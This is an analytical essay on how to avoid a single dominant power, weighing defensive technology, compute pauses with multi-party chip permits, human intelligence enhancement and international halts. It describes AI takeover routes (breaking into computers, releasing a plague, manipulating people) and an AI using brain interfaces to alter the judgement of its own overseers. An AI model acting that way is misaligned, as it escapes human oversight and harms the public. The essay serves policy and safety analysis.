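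To stop one agent from dominating, a rival has to be roughly as capable as the leading agent and independent of it. Under the simple rule that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined capability, people facing an AI nine times as capable as they are have a 10 per cent chance. Doubling their ability raises this to 18 per cent, and the next doubling of the AI's ability brings it back to 10 per cent. People who get their extra ability through an interface to the leader's model aren't independent, because the leader can cut the connection.

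Genetically enhanced people would be independent. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Millidge estimates that a trillion dollars, roughly what companies spend on data centres, could produce 10 million highly enhanced children a year at $100,000 each. But Millidge expects at least 40 to 50 years to pass before such people transform science and the economy. They could balance a leading AI only if AI stalled for decades or somebody stopped it, and if somebody stopped it, that would do more than enhancement to prevent one agent from dominating.

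Uploads could be fast enough and wouldn't require waiting for children to grow up. But a single upload could become the dominant agent, so a balance would need many uploads with different goals, with none far ahead of the others.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's wider programme is d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that don't hand more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that these two aims belong together because communities can stay independent when defence is easy, but if attack is easy they fight until the strongest rules or somebody who offers protection takes over permanently.

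Buterin's programme is organised around the ways an AI might take over. It could break into computers, so he wants mathematically verified software. It could release a plague, so he wants cleaner indoor air, early detection and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make. It could also manipulate people, so he favours tools such as Community Notes, which attaches corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them. The main form of human enhancement in the programme is brain interfaces, which he hopes will let people share their thoughts in more detail and cooperate better.

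Most of these defences don't need enhanced people, and Buterin expects present-day AI to help build them. Quicker defences save a follower only if an attack takes longer than the lag. They also do nothing against a leader that outgrows everyone else without attacking.

Defensive technology can even help a singleton. If only one state had a missile shield, it would be able to attack without fear of retaliation, and a ruler with excellent defences is hard to overthrow. Strong defences prevent a singleton only if they spread widely before anyone is far ahead.

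Spreading more general capabilities has its own danger. Nielsen (2024) observes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that new technologies give people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. If 1,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 63 per cent. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that governments have historically used catastrophes to seize power, and recommends defensive technology partly for this reason. Spreading dangerous capabilities before the defences are ready could therefore lead to the centralisation that Buterin wants to avoid.

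The criticism Buterin found most convincing was that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for any of this to mature. His main answer is to make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that isn't enough, he would support a "soft pause" that cuts the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed a permit each week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

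Any one of the three bodies could then stop most of the world's AI. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, the chance of a wrongful stop is 14 per cent. If chips needed only two of the three signatures, that chance would fall below 1 per cent, but the system would be less reliable in an emergency. If each body has a 70 per cent chance of refusing when it should, the chance of a stop is 97 per cent when chips need all three signatures and 78 per cent when they need two.

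Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He reasons that whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years, so something else has to follow the pause.

### Making people smarter during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares think enhancing people to keep pace with AI is as hopeless as racing cyborg horses against cars, but that enhancement could help after AI development stops. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they accept that a ban would eventually fail because researchers would find much cheaper ways to build AI or somebody would evade the ban. They think humanity therefore needs an "off-ramp", which maturing biotechnology might provide.

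Yudkowsky and Soares make their fullest case for human enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?* They believe that people could solve alignment in principle, but that today's researchers, like alchemists, can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely convinces them. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when their ideas fail, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also think researchers can't safely rely on an AI for the answer, because an AI clever enough to find it would already be dangerous and nobody could check what it proposed.

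A few people have solved very hard problems from little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting a plan to work when it wouldn't. Suppose one in ten proposed designs for a superintelligence is safe, and researchers approve 90 per cent of the safe designs and half of the unsafe ones. Only 17 per cent of the designs they approve are then safe. If enhanced researchers approve the same share of safe designs but only 1 per cent of unsafe ones, the figure rises to 91 per cent. Better judgement therefore greatly reduces the risk even if nobody invents a better design, but there is still a 9 per cent chance that the first approved design is unsafe.

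Yudkowsky and Soares would rather rely on enhanced people than on AI because modestly smarter people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. These people would need to be clever enough to design an AI they understood, but not superintelligent. The work would take many of them years or decades, so the plan can't run alongside an AI race, and its first step is to shut down the companies building frontier AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure the plan would work, and recommend it as one of several options.

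In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), which discusses human intelligence amplification (HIA), Benson-Tilsen suggests that enhanced people could also help to keep a halt in place. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to build an AI to do it. Smarter AI developers might also understand the danger better, and would find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were clearly smarter and better informed than they were. But the halt has to begin decades before enhanced people grow up, so they could only help to renew it.

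### What could go wrong with the plan

Millidge expects 15 to 30 years to pass before the genetic technology is ready for wide use, and at least 20 more before the children can contribute much. If a halt has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 40 per cent chance of lasting 45 years. At 5 per cent a year, the chance is only 10 per cent. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which Benson-Tilsen collects possible objections to enhancement, thinks $200 million to $1 billion could make the technology work within five to ten years. That would shorten the wait to about 30 years, and a halt with a 2 per cent annual risk would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting that long. But the halt would first have to begin, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed proposal for one, concedes that the political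 will doesn't yet exist.

Enhanced people might also work on AI. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes research that needs huge training runs from research that mainly needs new ideas. Enhancement would speed up the second kind most, and governments would find that kind hardest to police because people can do it on ordinary computers. Enhancement would help regulation less, because persuading voters and negotiating with other governments take time however clever the negotiators are.

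Enhancement doesn't solve the problem if it speeds up alignment research and AI development equally. If dangerous AI is ten years away and a solution to alignment is twenty, doubling the speed of both shortens those times to five years and ten. Dangerous AI would still arrive first, and everyone would have less time to respond. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up alignment research much more than AI development, or if a halt holds back AI development while alignment research continues.

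Benson-Tilsen, who supports enhancement, offers a quick argument that raising human intelligence should probably reduce the risk from AI. Few people think that lowering it would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest. The argument is weaker than it looks because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a large change in either direction could disrupt them, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges.

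Greater intelligence might not bring better judgement either. One commenter pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This shows that intelligence isn't enough, but it may still help, because the share of people with lower IQs who work on those risks is also tiny and may be even smaller. A more worrying possibility is that enhancement would raise what IQ tests measure without making people wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult without an adult's self-control.

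Alignment research would benefit most from extremely clever people, while AI development would also benefit from large numbers of moderately clever ones. This suggests enhancing a small group by a large amount, but that option also carries the greatest risk of concentrating power.

### How enhancement could create a singleton

Society would come to depend on the decisions of highly enhanced people, and Millidge thinks making them trustworthy would be harder than aligning AI. People are known to have selfish drives, plot coups and behave worse when they gain power. Developers can restart an AI from an earlier version, test copies of it and read some of its reasoning, but nobody can do these things with a person. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in a well-designed institution.

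*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, argues that slightly altered humans raised in human societies would probably have recognisably human values. They would also grow up in different families and countries, so no single laboratory would control them. They would need the same air and food as everyone else, and laws that protected them would tend to protect others too.

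Millidge sees the differences between enhanced people as a disadvantage, because society would have to make each person trustworthy, whereas developers can copy one well-aligned AI. But these differences also make it harder for enhanced people to take over together. Suppose each person, or each AI design, has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. With 100 copies of one AI, there is a 1 per cent chance that all are dangerous. With 100 enhanced people whose characters are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous, but almost no chance that most are. Enhanced people are therefore safer than the AI copies if a takeover needs many conspirators, but more dangerous if one is enough. Their characters could also become less independent. Benson-Tilsen fears that the first enhanced people might form a close community, share the same mistakes and persuade everyone else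 to trust them.

The usual remedy is broad access to enhancement. Benson-Tilsen argues that societies normally restrain dangerous minorities because the majority is stronger, and that enhancement would preserve that advantage if most people can get it. Others worry about a permanent split between an enhanced class and everyone else. A commenter on the reply to Millidge thinks this unlikely for several generations, because parents would adopt the technology gradually and want different amounts of it. The commenter adds that parents could influence only the genetic part of intelligence that scientists understand, perhaps a fifth of the variation, so the groups would overlap. This argument is reassuring about a free market in embryo selection but applies less to a government that enhances a selected group in secret or by decree.

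Brain-computer interfaces could concentrate power in the companies that make them. Buterin notes that the leading projects are proprietary, and wants a security-focused open-source movement to take the lead. A company could gain influence without writing signals into anybody's brain. If its software turns weak brain signals into likely words, a slight bias towards some words could change what millions of users say. Open code would help outsiders look for such a bias, but they might still miss one in the decoding model's learned weights.

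Connecting people's brains to an AI they didn't trust would be even more dangerous, as Shulman warned in reply to *We have to Upgrade*. If those people were also its overseers, the AI could alter the judgement they needed to keep it in check. Bostrom lists mind control among the technologies that might make a singleton permanently stable. An interface that only reads the brain is safer, though an AI could still use what it learned to manipulate the user through an ordinary screen.

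### The treaty paradox

A halt to AI development can reliably prevent a singleton only if it stops every project, including those of the strongest states. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. To make the halt unbreakable, that body would need enough force to defeat any state that expelled its inspectors, which would give it the first of a singleton's two powers.

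Countries could enforce the halt without a central body and still move toward a singleton. Suppose every country sold chips only to countries that respect the halt, and joined in punishing those that don't. This would work like the self-enforcing moral code on Bostrom's list of singletons. A single prohibition covers too little to meet his definition, but enforcing it might require further rules about chip factories, electricity and scientific publishing, and each would bring the arrangement closer to meeting it.

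| Form of halt | Can it stop the strongest state? | Can members end it? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a right to withdraw | No | Yes, separately | No |
| Coalition of major powers | While the others stay united | Yes, by leaving | No |
| World body with superior force | Yes | Only if it lets them | Nearly, or fully if its remit is wide |
| Self-enforcing worldwide code | Yes | Only if many abandon it together | Only if it covers enough |

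Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that governments can already ban dangerous technologies, that the ban would bind governments too, and that nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons and allows members to withdraw, as North Korea did in 2003. A ban meant to stop everybody can't make either concession. Inspectors would also have to look into many more people's business, because AI chips do ordinary work throughout the economy, while uranium has few uses.

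Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an early halt would be much less intrusive than a late one, because frontier AI still needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. If the halt began after laptops were powerful enough to build such AI, it would have to extend into people's homes. To prevent that, they would limit the advanced chips individuals may own and ban research that could make AI cheaper to build (*Chapter 13* of their supplement).

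Abecassis, who works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the halt as a defensive military coalition of former rivals. Such a coalition isn't a singleton, because its members keep their armies and can leave. But this also means that one powerful member could leave and resume the race, so the halt gives members less protection from a singleton when leaving is easier.

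A permanent, unbreakable halt would therefore create much of what it was supposed to prevent. A more modest halt could aim to prevent, for a few decades, any agency from becoming generally supreme. It would cover one technology, leave states their other powers, and let its members end it together. It could still fail, but it is a consistent way to oppose a singleton.

It also leaves open what happens when the halt ends. If enhanced researchers solve alignment, somebody may build a superintelligence that no one else can challenge. Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent human extinction, and an aligned singleton is compatible with that goal. People who mainly fear misrule could restate their aim as preventing an uncontrolled or unaccountable singleton. Bostrom's definition allows for an accountable one, since it includes a democratic world republic. He adds that a singleton set up in advance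 might share the benefits of new technology more fairly than one formed by whoever won a race.

A singleton would be accountable if its subjects could find out what it was doing, change its goals and replace the people or AIs in charge. Such a singleton could in principle defeat every coup and still hand over power after losing an election, but it would also be strong enough to ignore the result. Its accountability therefore depends on whether the police, armies and machines that enforce its decisions would refuse an unlawful order. Dividing control among separate bodies, as Buterin's signatures do for chips, makes that refusal more likely.

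Many people may not trust any such arrangement. Buterin ran nine small online polls asking whether people would prefer a ten-year delay of advanced AI for everyone or a ten-year monopoly on it for a single group, such as a company, a government or a multinational body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, and in seven the margin was at least two to one. The respondents were self-selected, but their answers suggest that an international body would have to earn its legitimacy. The restated aim also has a drawback, since even a well-run singleton leaves people nowhere to emigrate and no independent society to learn from.

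Enhanced people would have a clearer role under the restated aim than in a contest of strength. Someone would have to understand a superintelligence's plans well enough to object to them, and enhanced overseers could follow more of its reasoning than anyone can today. Their objections would matter only if they also controlled something the superintelligence needed, such as permission for its chips to run, and if everyone else could remove the overseers.
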